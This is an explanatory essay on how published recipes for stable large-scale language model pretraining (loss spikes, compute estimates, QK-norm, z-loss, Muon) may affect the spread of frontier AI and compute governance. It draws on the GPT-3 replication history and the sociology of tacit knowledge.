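# Published recipes for stable large-scale pretraining and the spread of frontier AI capability

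## Large pretraining runs and why their stability bears on who can build AI

Pretraining is the first and longest phase of building a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model processes trillions of words of text and learns to predict what comes next. At the largest scale, developers run this phase on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and it uses so much of their computing budget that they can seldom repeat it. During such a run, the model's error can suddenly jump after falling smoothly for weeks, and sometimes the model never recovers.

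Since 2025, several developers have reported very large training runs without sudden jumps in loss, and have published their methods. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reported a run of 15.5 trillion tokens without one such jump, and it prompted the question of how these methods affect who can build AI. If others can follow them, smaller laboratories and states might build models that only a handful of companies could build before, and governments would be less able to govern AI by controlling chips. That reasoning is plausible, but it has several steps, some of which are easy to miss.

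### What happens in a run

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a plain-English guide that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wrote for Congress, gives the example of "unbelievable", which may become "un", "believe" and "able". The model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. They start out more or less random, and training adjusts them.

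At each training step, the model takes in a batch of text, which can contain tens of millions of tokens, and at every position assigns a probability to each possible next token (the forward pass). The software compares those probabilities with the tokens that actually came next, then works backwards through the model to find which small change to each parameter would have reduced the error (the backward pass). An algorithm called the optimiser makes the changes, and engineers choose a number called the learning rate that controls how large they are. A large run takes hundreds of thousands of these steps.

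Phases after pretraining teach the model to handle longer documents, follow instructions and carry out tasks. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) reports that pretraining still accounts for most of the computation used to train the team's own models. The team, which is based at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and has no connection with Kimi K2, therefore settled its main choices beforehand in small trial runs. Engineers often arrange such trials as a scaling ladder, a series of runs of increasing size that helps them predict how the large run will behave and find faults before it starts.

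Many recent large models are mixtures of experts. In a "dense" model, every parameter helps process every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, much of the network is divided into many sub-networks, and each token passes through only a few of them. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 375 billion parameters but uses only about 23 billion, called its active parameters, for any given token. The number of active parameters largely determines how much arithmetic training requires.

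### Loss, and what a spike does

Developers track a training run by its loss, a measure of prediction error. For a single token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 37% gives a loss of about 1, and a probability of one in a thousand gives a loss of about 7. The average loss over a batch drops quickly at first, then more slowly. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls along smooth, predictable curves as developers increase model size, data and computing power. This regularity helps make small trial runs informative and makes departures from the curve easy to see.

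A loss spike is such a departure: a sharp jump in a curve that was otherwise going down. The K2 Team uses an exact rule to decide what counts. It takes the median loss over a trailing window of 1% of the run, and the median distance of the individual losses from that median (MAD, for median absolute deviation), and computes

z = (loss − median) / (1.4826 × MAD).

The constant scales the result to roughly match a standard deviation. A spike begins when z passes 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three consecutive steps.

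*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), by the developers of the Ling models, distinguishes narrow loss spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can push a model's test results down towards random guessing. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious kind, called time-bomb spikes, which are terminal failures that emerge only after prolonged training. A scaling ladder may miss these because its short, cheap trials can end well before the failure appears.

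Developers save the state of the model at regular intervals, in files called checkpoints, so that they can go back after a harmful spike. A restart from the latest checkpoint loses little, but a rollback to an earlier one makes the whole cluster repeat work, since the chips train one model together and cannot carry on separately. Engineers may also skip the offending text or lower the learning rate. *ZClip* (2025), a paper on a method for damping spikes, counts the labour of these manual repairs among the costs. A stable run is a pretraining run that finishes without damaging spikes or the rollbacks they force.

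### Counting the compute

How expensive a lost day is depends on the size of the run. The usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that training takes, and for pretraining there is a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens.

The factor of six comes from Kaplan and colleagues. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about twice as many, which adds four more. Counting only active parameters matters for mixtures of experts, and the worked estimates in *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, do this.

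Suppose a hypothetical model has 100 billion parameters, of which 10 billion are active, and is trained on 2 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, training takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹², or 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. If each chip sustains 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the run needs about 2,800 chip-days, so 1,000 chips would finish in just under three days. With ten times as many active parameters and tokens, the compute grows a hundredfold, and 10,000 chips need four weeks. If a spike in the larger run forces a rollback that loses one day of training, the developer loses 10,000 chip-days, more than three times what it took to train the small model.

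The rule is rough because it ignores part of the computation in attention, the mechanism by which a model relates tokens to one another. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper introducing GPT-3, made the same simplification because attention typically took less than 10% of the total. A more detailed count in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) is 12% higher than the rule's estimate for Llama 2 7B, a dense model from Meta. The rule also covers only pretraining. Reinforcement learning, a later phase in which the model learns from scored attempts at tasks, needs its own estimate because the model must first generate the attempts. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) includes such an estimate.

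The rule counts each token once, so it also leaves out trial runs before the main one and work that rollbacks discard. This omission matters more here because stability reduces that extra compute, but not the 6 × active parameters × tokens that even a perfect run needs. Published methods can reduce that part too if they let a model reach the same loss with less compute, but that is a gain in algorithmic efficiency rather than stability.

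### Know-how and chips

Training a large model takes skilled people as well as chips and data. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model AI progress around computing power but caution that having a lot of it does not guarantee success, because large training runs are a hard engineering problem that requires talented researchers. Some of what those researchers know is explicit knowledge, which they can write down, such as a learning rate or a rule for when to return to a checkpoint. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and cannot fully write down, such as a feel for which odd-looking loss curves will recover and which mean trouble. A recipe, the published set of design choices, settings and checks for carrying out a run, can convey the explicit part.

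Compute governance is policy that controls or monitors AI development through chips, data centres and training compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for it. Large-scale training often takes thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power, so outsiders can detect it. Governments can keep chips from a buyer because they are physical objects. Regulators can count chips and the operations they perform, and only a few firms control key steps in making them. Data, algorithms and trained models lack these advantages because anyone can copy them, and one person's use takes nothing from another's. Governments use compute thresholds and export controls on chips. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties or limits apply. Using the same arithmetic as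 above, the European Commission's guidelines, as reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, put a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Sastry and colleagues also note that the approach weakens as algorithms improve, because the same number of chips can then produce more capable models than when policymakers chose their limits.

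### The claim in five links

A training recipe falls on the side of things that anyone can copy. The claim that published recipes for stable runs will spread frontier AI, and so weaken compute governance, can be set out as a chain:

1. Skill was scarce. Few organisations knew how to carry a very large pretraining run to its end without ruinous instability, and the lack of that skill kept others out.
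2. The skill is now published. Technical reports contain enough of it to matter.
3. The published form works for others, on their own chips, with their own data and staff.
4. Those others approach the frontier sooner than they would have done without it.
5. Controls on computing power therefore lose force.

Published recipes may fail to spread the ability to build frontier AI for several independent reasons. A lack of money and chips may have kept most organisations out, so even an excellent recipe would remove an obstacle that few of them had reached. A report may list every setting but omit the judgement used to choose them. A complete recipe may be specific to one model design and one type of cluster. A newcomer with a smooth loss curve may still end up with a mediocre model because its data were poor or it lacked the means for the later phases of training.

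Published recipes for stable pretraining could make government controls on chips matter less or more. If a laboratory with few chips can now train a strong model on them, a limit on chips constrains it less. But if lack of skill used to be a second barrier and no longer is, chips become the main remaining barrier to building such models, and the controls might matter more. Which effect dominates seems to depend on how much compute the newcomers have relative to what the model needs.

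The later links can also be true without the earlier ones. A developer can train its model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation) or start from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Neither route requires a recipe for a stable run of 15 trillion tokens. The arrival of a capable newcomer is therefore weak evidence for the whole chain unless something connects its success to the published methods.

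Five-step arguments also tend to seem more secure than they are. If each step has an 80% chance of holding when the previous ones do, all five have about a 33% chance of holding together. These numbers are only illustrative, and part of the claim could still hold if one step failed.

### Past frontier and present frontier

The fourth link concerns approaching the frontier, which is the capability of the best models at a given date. Because the frontier moves, reaching the scale of a model that led the field two or three years ago is different from reaching the level of today's leading models, and treating the two as the same causes a good deal of confusion.

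Pilz and colleagues give a way to keep them apart. They write the performance p that a developer gets from an investment i as

p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where f_h turns money into computing operations and f_a turns operations into performance. Both functions improve with time, as chips get cheaper and algorithms get better. The improvement has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less than before, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys more than before, and this helps the largest investors as well.

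As an invented example, suppose the compute needed for any given performance halves every year, and a second-tier developer has a tenth of the leader's compute. After a little over three years, the second-tier developer can match what the leader could do at the start. But the leader, with the same compute as before, can now train a model that would have taken ten times as much at the start, so the ratio between their effective compute is still ten to one. If the leader has bought more chips in the meantime, that ratio has grown.

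This result assumes that everybody receives the improvements equally. Pilz and colleagues later drop that assumption, mainly because leading developers keep many of their methods to themselves. Published recipes may instead favor followers. If the leaders already knew privately how to keep a large run stable, a public recipe would help followers much more and narrow the gap. The gap would narrow only once, by the value of that knowledge, and the leaders would keep their advantage in chips and other unpublished methods. Pilz and colleagues also point to tasks with a performance ceiling, where more compute eventually stops helping the leader and followers catch up.

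The level of capability that matters to a policymaker depends on what they are worried about. A state that wants its rivals to stay behind cares about their distance from today's best models, while someone worried that a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon cares about a fixed level of capability, which stays just as dangerous after the leading developers have passed it. According to Pilz and colleagues, the largest investors will probably reach such capabilities first and others will reach them later, which leaves time in between to prepare defences. A pretraining recipe could shorten that time even if it did nothing to close the gap with the best models.

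## How scarce engineering skill slowed the spread of GPT-3-scale models

The argument begins with the claim that a shortage of engineering skill kept most organisations from training large models. The best test of this claim is GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI described in May 2020. Several organisations wanted a similar model, at least two set out to copy it, and a researcher later estimated the money, people and time that copying it took. OpenAI had published the settings it used, so if a lack of skill held others back, we need to explain why the published method was not enough. Sociologists of science have an explanation, which they have tested on lasers and, in most detail, nuclear weapons.

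### Knowledge that does not travel on paper

The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in mid-twentieth-century Britain, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), traces the idea to Polanyi's fear that governments would try to plan science. If the essential knowledge of science was personal, no ministry could possess it.

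The sociologist Harry Collins applied the idea in *The TEA Set* (1974), a study of laboratories trying to copy a new type of gas laser. None got one running from written sources alone, and those that succeeded had all been in touch with people from a laboratory that already had one. Physicists had the same difficulty with the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on it, but according to Dennis, builders elsewhere often failed until they brought in one of Lawrence's students.

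MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, extended the argument to the atomic bomb in a chapter written with Graham Spinardi and first published in 1995. Their everyday example of tacit knowledge is riding a bicycle. They predict that technology spreads more easily when the knowledge behind it is explicit, because copying that knowledge is much easier than producing it in the first place. But people who lack tacit knowledge, and have no prolonged contact with those who hold it, have to create it again, and there is no reason to expect that to be easier for them than it was for the originators.

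Their first evidence is the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, whose founders thought that nearly all the difficulty lay in producing plutonium and enriched uranium. The first plan called for 18 senior physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff had grown to about 3,000. Some of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but much of it came from tasks the physicists had assumed were routine, such as casting high explosive without cracks or bubbles. This is good evidence that published physics was not enough, but weaker evidence that the missing knowledge was tacit, since much of what Los Alamos learned was new and its staff could write it down once they had found it.

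Interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of the weapons laboratories give more direct evidence. By the 1980s the designers relied on simulation programs of 100,000 to a million lines, but they said their work still depended on judgement about which parts of a program to trust. One of them tried to put this judgement into a classified textbook but could not. They said a new designer needed about five years to become useful, and that the United States had around fifty good ones in the late 1980s. MacKenzie points out that some of this testimony was part of a campaign against a nuclear test ban, which gave the designers a motive to stress how much they learned from testing.

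The spread of nuclear weapons provides a third body of evidence, but it is hard to interpret. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its designers had access to all the explicit knowledge from Los Alamos, yet their first two tests fizzled. They had also chosen very different designs with novel materials, so the failures may have been due as much to ambition as to a lack of skill. The Soviet Union had documents from the spy Klaus Fuchs and still took four years to build a bomb, slightly longer than the original project, but it also had to build an entire nuclear industry.

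Livermore's own Nth Country Experiment is a case on the other side. According to Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb*, the laboratory chose three young physicists because they were ignorant of the subject and gave them only unclassified sources, to see whether they could produce a credible design. A paper design does not involve machining or explosives work, where MacKenzie and Spinardi find much of the tacit skill, so the experiment counts against only part of their argument.

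Both sides of this debate can accept two points that bear on AI. First, MacKenzie describes control over fissile material as the most prominent barrier to proliferation up to that time, so even in the example most often used to support the theory, a scarce physical input was a more prominent barrier than skill. Second, Dennis calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" and concludes that a programme without it fails more often at first, costs more and takes longer, but can still succeed.

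### How far the comparison fits software

One objection is that tacit and explicit knowledge have no sharp boundary. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, the standard method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built the skill into a machine, and laboratories now buy the machine and train people to operate it. Companies can also buy particle accelerators. MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge covers both what nobody has written down yet and what nobody can write down, and only the second kind is a lasting barrier. Much of the skill in a new field seems to be of the first kind.

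Software shortens the process of acquiring this engineering skill. A program both records a procedure and carries it out, so anyone who copies it gets part of its writers' skill without having to understand all of it. Two free toolkits, Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's DeepSpeed, handle the difficult work of splitting a very large model across many chips, and several of the projects that followed GPT-3 used them.

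Training engineers can also observe their work more closely than bomb designers could. A nuclear explosion destroys nearby sensors, and instruments inside the device would stop it from working, so each expensive test gave designers mostly a combined result that several different physical models might explain. A training team can read the loss at every step, record almost any quantity inside the model, and reload a checkpoint to try again, so it should gain practical skill faster.

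Still, the comparison holds in some respects. The weapons laboratories needed judgement to use their elaborate software. No one can rehearse a full-size training run cheaply, and some faults appear only late in one. Training skill also seems to spread through people. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, finished training a 20-billion-parameter model called GPT-NeoX-20B in January 2022. Stella Biderman, one of its main contributors, recalled that the team had already trained several smaller models and had spent a lot of time talking to researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. This fits the pattern Collins described. If the theory applies to large training runs, even those who have the chips will face a delay, though probably a shorter one than with bombs.

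### From GPT-3 to a copy

The best measurement of that delay is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), a set of nine case studies by Ben Cottier. He defined a GPT-3-like model as a dense model that learned to predict text and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train, about a third of GPT-3's training compute. Seven of the nine models meet this definition. He included the other two, GPT-NeoX-20B and the Chinese PanGu-alpha, because the attempts were informative, though both models are clearly weaker than GPT-3. He spent about 500 hours on the project, using published papers, his own estimates, and interviews or emails with about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models.

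DeepMind took seven months to produce Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, but kept it private. Meta was the first organisation to deliberately replicate GPT-3 and publish the result. It released OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3 appeared. Cottier knew of only one other explicit attempt, by EleutherAI, which fell short.

The 23-month figure depends on counting OPT-175B as a successful replication of GPT-3, which is debatable. OPT-175B scored about 2% lower than GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks, exactly the margin that Rethink Priorities allowed for a replication, and researchers had to apply for the parameters. Cottier later wrote that if he were starting again he probably would not count it. BLOOM, which a collaboration around the company Hugging Face finished in July 2022, performed at a similar level and anyone could download it, so a stricter count might be 26 months. Cottier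 was also 90% confident that in mid-November 2022, two and a half years after GPT-3, no model that was uncontroversially better than GPT-3 was available for anyone to download. The broad finding of two years or more still holds under these stricter criteria.

Not all of that time was spent learning the skill. According to Rethink Priorities, DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips, but they built their own models only after GPT-3 convinced them that a language model of this size would be so useful. Skill was therefore hardly a barrier for the strongest laboratories. It matters more for the organisations below them, for which the cost estimates are more informative. Brackets in the table give 90% confidence intervals.

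| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including trials and failures | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Cottier counted core team members from the papers' contribution lists, including people who built the model or measured its main abilities and leaving out those who studied only its social biases or wider effects. He estimated the cost of the final training run by multiplying its compute by an estimated price per operation. His estimate of each project's total compute is the weakest step, because developers rarely report what they spend on experiments and failed runs. Based on one expert's opinion and his own intuition, he assumed that a project uses about three times the compute of its final run,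 with a plausible range of two to five times.

The final training run for a GPT-3-scale model became about seven times cheaper in two years, which Cottier attributes mainly to better chips. Meta trained on Nvidia's A100, which can be up to six times as efficient as the V100 that OpenAI used, at a similar rental price. Cottier later added that Meta also used its chips more fully, reportedly getting 47% of their theoretical speed, compared with 21% for OpenAI. The A100's peak speed is about 2.5 times the V100's, so if the reports are comparable, which he doubts, fuller use of the chips contributed nearly as much as their higher peak speed. Some of that fuller use came from the new hardware and some from better software and engineering, but the figures don't show how much came from each.

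### What skill was worth in money

Money and skill can partly replace each other, and Rethink Priorities has a small model of how. In slightly rearranged form it is

total compute cost = K × Q × p × D / U.

Q is the number of FLOP in the final run, and p is the list price per FLOP on a rented chip running at full speed. U, the utilisation, is the share of full speed that the team achieves. D is the price the team pays divided by the list price, and it is lower for teams that own their chips. K is total compute divided by the compute of the final run, so every trial, bug and abandoned attempt raises it.

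For GPT-3, Q is 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, and an A100 from Google's cloud cost about $0.0026 per 10¹⁵ FLOP in 2022. Multiplying them gives about $0.8 million, the price of a perfect run at the list price. The other three terms decide how far a real team ends up from it. Cottier worked through three budgets:

| Budget | U | K | D | Resulting cost | Who could manage it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 50% | 2 | 0.30 | about $1.0 million | Only top laboratories |
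| $3 million | 40% | 4 | 0.35 | about $2.9 million | A start-up with $10 million in capital and four engineers with at least a year's experience each |
| $10 million | 30% | 5 | 0.63 | about $8.6 million | Four people with two years' experience between them |

His main estimate is that a total budget of about $2 million would have been enough only for the top three to seven laboratories, while about $10 million would have been enough for roughly four people with a combined two years of full-time experience training models of at least a billion parameters. He gave a range of three to seven because he was more than 80% confident that Google Research, DeepMind and OpenAI belonged in the group, and more than 10% confident that Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Baidu did.

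The top and bottom rows of the table differ almost ninefold in cost. Skill accounts for a little over fourfold, since the factors of about 1.7 for utilisation and 2.5 for wasted compute multiply to that amount. The remaining factor of two comes from owning chips instead of renting them, which depends on capital. On these assumptions, a strong team saved roughly three-quarters of what a beginner would have spent, but a determined company or government could have paid the difference.

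The two estimates have overlapping 90% intervals, $0.5 million to $5 million for the $2 million figure and $3 million to $30 million for the $10 million figure. Cottier was about 70% confident in the conclusions, allowing for a factor of two in either direction, and he concedes that utilisation does not really rise linearly with experience. The model also leaves out how long a team takes. A weak but well-funded team might eventually succeed, as Dennis would expect, but a year late.

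### Compute first, expertise second

Rethink Priorities concludes from the case studies that access to compute was the largest obstacle, followed by machine-learning and engineering expertise, and that data and published ideas mattered much less.

One argument for the ranking is cost. Cottier put the labour bill for an average project at $1.7 million and total compute at about 16 times that, with an interval from 3 to 81 times. He warns that the labour figure counts only salaries. This is a serious gap, because salaries don't measure how scarce a skill is. If only a few dozen people in the world can do a job and most of them are content where they are, an outsider may be unable to hire them at anything like their present salaries.

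Cottier was 85% confident that no university, very small company, independent group or state laboratory had produced a publicly known GPT-3-like model by itself in the two years after GPT-3. Every publicly known model of this kind came from a company that did machine-learning research and had more than $10 million, or from a partnership with such a company. Smaller groups made substantial progress when sponsors supplied computing power. The cloud company CoreWeave provided it to EleutherAI, and French research agencies spent more than $3 million on computing power for BLOOM. Sponsored compute ranks second among the factors that sped the spread of these models, behind the publicity around GPT-3 and ahead of open-source training tools.

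EleutherAI's leading engineer, Sid Black, told Cottier that the team had lacked compute more than talent. Cottier estimated a 65% chance that EleutherAI could have replicated GPT-3 by February 2022 if it had had enough chips. He cautioned that people who have not yet done something on this scale are more likely to underestimate the difficulty than to overestimate it.

The effect of published settings also suggests that missing instructions were a modest part of the problem. In all nine cases the developers disclosed their architecture, training process and hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that engineers choose before training). Rethink Priorities estimates that a full list of hyperparameters saves about 8% of the compute needed to replicate a model (interval 1% to 20%). EleutherAI took its settings from GPT-3 and saved perhaps a month. The lack of ready-made training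 code delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta, which had more engineers, by about two weeks. These figures are one careful person's guesses, but the times are all short compared with 23 months.

Scarce engineering skill slowed some organisations down, but for most of those left out, a lack of chips was the first problem, and a better recipe would not have solved it. The first link in the argument, that scarce skill slowed the spread of these models, therefore holds only in a weaker form than the claim requires.

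The main obstacle can change as compute gets cheaper, though. In March 2022 DeepMind published new scaling laws, which showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Cottier estimated that a model of about 15 billion parameters trained on 1.2 trillion tokens could match GPT-3 with about 10²³ FLOP, a third of the original compute. He expected about 100 more organisations to build GPT-3-like models by August 2024 if talent were no obstacle, but only 20 once he allowed for it. Both figures are intuitions, but they imply that he thought lack of expertise would stop four out of five organisations that could otherwise have built such a model at the lower price. Published know-how is most useful to organisations that can afford the chips but have never done a large training run.

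It is hard to say how well this applies to current models. Cottier acknowledges that he covers only a handful of cases from one narrow field, that his estimates often span a factor of ten, and that the study includes almost nothing from after September 2022. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, and Kimi K2 on about fifty times as many. Longer runs on larger clusters cost more, which makes compute a greater barrier, but they also leave more time for things to go wrong.

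### What Meta's engineers had to do

Meta released the unusually frank logbook that its engineers kept while training OPT-175B. In the accompanying paper, they report that hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts over two months, and that they took more than 100 servers out of service. Each time, someone had to pause the run, test the machines, remove the faulty ones and restart from a checkpoint. A more stable optimiser or model design would not have prevented these restarts, because the faults were in the cluster's hardware.

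The other problem was that the loss diverged several times, meaning it climbed and did not come back down. The engineers found they could usually rescue the run by returning to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate by hand. As a result, a graph of the learning rate shows a series of manual cuts instead of a textbook schedule's smooth curve.

Choosing a checkpoint to restart from was difficult because one saved shortly before the visible jump might already carry the fault. The team learned to watch two signals. One was the loss scale, a multiplier that keeps very small numbers from being rounded to zero when chips compute with low precision. It collapsed towards zero when a run was going wrong. The other was the size of the activations, or intermediate values, in the model's last layer. The team looked for a checkpoint where the loss scale was still healthy and after which the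 activations shrank instead of growing without limit.

At one stage they also switched to a simpler optimiser, but progress stalled and they changed back. Tightening the limit on gradient size, which caps how far one batch can move the parameters, helped early in the run.

The logbook is an unusually direct record of tacit knowledge becoming explicit. The team learned its rule for choosing a restart point during the run and could then state it in one sentence. Later teams can use the rule to avoid some of the same trouble, but it suits one model, on one type of chip, with one numerical format. A team whose run fails in some other way will need the habit of looking for the right signal. The logbook gives examples of that habit, but reading them is not enough to acquire it.

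### Five to ten people at OpenAI

Judging by a more recent estimate, little of this scarcity seems to remain. In April 2025 OpenAI published *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a recorded conversation between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and some of the people who had trained that model. Altman asked how small a team from OpenAI could now retrain GPT-4 from scratch, using all the company's knowledge and systems. The answer was that five to ten people could probably do it. GPT-4 had been the leading model two years earlier, and building it had taken a far larger effort.

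The estimate was offhand and nobody has tested it in public, but there is little reason to doubt it. It depends heavily, however, on the condition in Altman's question. Those five to ten people would start with OpenAI's training code, already debugged on OpenAI's clusters, along with its prepared data and its records of earlier failures. They would also have trained such models themselves and could consult the engineers who wrote the software. In Cottier's terms, they would begin with high utilisation and a K not far above one, and they would already have the skills they need. They resemble experienced bomb designers who have the codes and test results to hand. The estimate therefore covers only the labour that remains when the skill and tools are already in place.

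The OpenAI engineers' estimate of five to ten people for GPT-4 is much less informative about a government laboratory or a start-up that has never trained a large model. The comparable estimate for a newcomer is Cottier's four people with $10 million, but that was for GPT-3. GPT-4 was a much larger undertaking, and nobody seems to have made a similarly careful estimate for it. Five to ten newcomers would have to write or adapt the training code, prepare the data and learn how their own cluster behaves before they could do what OpenAI's engineers had in mind. How much of that work they could skip depends on what other developers have published.

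## What the published training recipes explain and what they leave out

Four teams have published detailed accounts of their efforts to keep a very large training run stable. Moonshot AI did so in *Kimi K2*. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar et al., 2026) describes how the American start-up Arcee AI and its partners trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens. *Step 3.5 Flash* (StepFun Team, 2026) describes how the Chinese company StepFun trained its model on a similar amount. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford, publishes its experiments as they run. In August 2026 it started a run of about 18 trillion tokens, which Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, expects to take about three months.

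None of these recipes is complete, but they overlap enough for a reader to put together a current one. All four models are mixtures of experts. A team following the recipe would start with trial runs, settle how the model normalises its internal values, choose an optimiser, balance the experts and then monitor the full run, with each step guarding against a different kind of failure.

### The scaling ladder

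Engineers plot the final loss of each trial run in a ladder against the compute it used, fit a curve through the points, and extend the curve to predict the full-size model's final loss. Without that prediction, a large run can go wrong for weeks without anyone noticing, because its loss is still falling and nobody knows how fast it should fall.

Marin's ladder for its current run had four models, ranging from 1.6 billion parameters (61 million active) to 27.7 billion (about 1.2 billion active). Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026), a Chinese news article on the project, reports that the whole ladder used about 1% of the compute planned for the full run. Hall writes that an earlier set of dense models allows the team to predict the performance of models 300 times larger to within 0.2%, and that a mixture of experts with 129 billion parameters finished within 1% of the loss the team had predicted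 and registered beforehand. These are Marin's own figures, but registering a prediction in advance makes it harder to adjust afterwards.

Developers also use small runs to choose a design. Moonshot's engineers kept the number of active parameters fixed and varied the total number of experts. Trial models with 48 experts for each active one reached the same loss with about 41% less compute than those with eight for each active one, so the engineers gave *Kimi K2* 384 experts, of which eight work on each token. Microsoft AI (2026) likewise used a framework built around scaling to make its pretraining decisions for the trillion-parameter MAI-Thinking-1.

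Marin's engineers found one fault on the ladder in time to fix it. According to Huxiu, the gradient norm, which measures the size of the gradient computed from a batch, grew to more than 4 as they extended training to more tokens. Further trials indicated that a run could diverge completely partway through under some conditions, such as very large batches. The engineers fixed this by adding a small penalty, called logit z-loss, to the ordinary loss.

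The reason it helps lies in how a model produces probabilities. Its last layer gives each possible next token a number x, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(x_i) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(x_j).

Adding the same constant c to every logit multiplies both exp(x_i) and Z by exp(c), so the probabilities stay the same. The ordinary loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does nothing to stop all the logits from drifting upwards together. This drift matters because chips that compute with low precision handle very large numbers badly. The notes to an earlier Marin trial, *ZLoss vs Not 1.4B*, define the penalty as α(log Z)², where the constant α sets its strength. The penalty limits the drift by pulling log Z towards zero.

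The engineers also learned from the small runs what normal training looks like. In some of them, the gradient norm rose during the first 40% of training and fell again as the learning rate came down. If the gradient norm in the large run followed the same pattern, they did not need to intervene.

A ladder can only reveal faults that small models share with large ones, though. Before training an earlier dense model with 32 billion parameters, Marin's engineers ran trials at 22 billion and 70 billion, and both went smoothly. The 32-billion-parameter model's loss then spiked badly. Arcee tested more thoroughly, training two smaller models, Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini, on a full 10 trillion tokens each. Neither had a loss spike, but the first attempts at Trinity Large still failed. In Marin's current run, the full model has nearly 20 times as many parameters as the largest trial model.

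### Normalisation

Normalisation rescales a vector to a standard size, usually by dividing it by the root mean square of its entries, so that values cannot grow without limit as they pass through dozens of layers.

Attention is one place where such growth does harm. For each token the model computes a query vector q and a key vector k, and it scores how relevant token j is to token i by

score = q_i · k_j / √d,

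where d is the number of entries in each vector. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. Each layer has many attention heads, which do this side by side with their own query and key parameters. When one score becomes very large, a head puts nearly all its weight on a single token, and small changes in the parameters can then change its output abruptly. In *Kimi K2*, Moonshot's engineers associate scores above 1,000 with large loss spikes and occasional divergence.

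QK-norm prevents this by normalising the queries and keys before the model multiplies them. Dividing a vector by its root mean square gives it a length of √d, so the product of two such vectors cannot exceed d, and the score, which is that product divided by √d, cannot exceed √d. Trinity's vectors have 128 entries, so its scores cannot exceed about 11 before any learned scale factor is applied. Sirovatka and colleagues chose QK-norm mainly for stability.

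Marin began training its 32-billion-parameter model without QK-norm. Its retrospective describes a very spiky loss over the first 80,000 steps (2.7 trillion tokens), and the fixes its engineers tried did not work. They then added QK-norm to the partly trained model, kept the optimiser's internal state and warmed the learning rate up again. The loss settled, and they trained on another 3.8 trillion tokens. In their notes from the time, the engineers wrote that they had known QK-norm was a good idea but had thought their run did not need it.

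Arcee's engineers also normalise the output of each layer. A layer reads a running total, computes something from it and adds the result back. If L layers each add an unrelated vector of size 1, the total grows to about √L. Trinity's output normalisation therefore starts with a scale of 1/√L, about 0.13 for 60 layers, which keeps the total at a similar size at any depth. This may also help spread tokens more evenly across the experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick studied untrained models in *Depth scaling and Muon enable balanced expert usage in MoE training* and found that if the vectors for different tokens become too alike, the model sends those tokens to the same few experts.

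### The optimiser and QK-Clip

Moonshot, Arcee and StepFun all used Muon, a newer optimiser than the standard AdamW. In Moonshot's earlier experiments, Muon reached substantially better results than AdamW with the same compute and data. But it also makes attention scores more likely to grow out of control.

Moonshot's engineers suspect that attention scores grow larger under Muon than under AdamW because Muon's updates are more likely to enlarge parameters that are already large. An update to a matrix of parameters can be split into independent directions, each with its own strength. A typical AdamW update is strong in a few directions and weak in the rest, while Muon gives all of them equal strength, so a Muon update is more likely to line up with a direction in which the parameters are already large. Attention multiplies the query parameters by the key parameters, so growth in both compounds.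 When the team trained a model with 9 billion active parameters using plain Muon, its largest attention score quickly passed 1,000.

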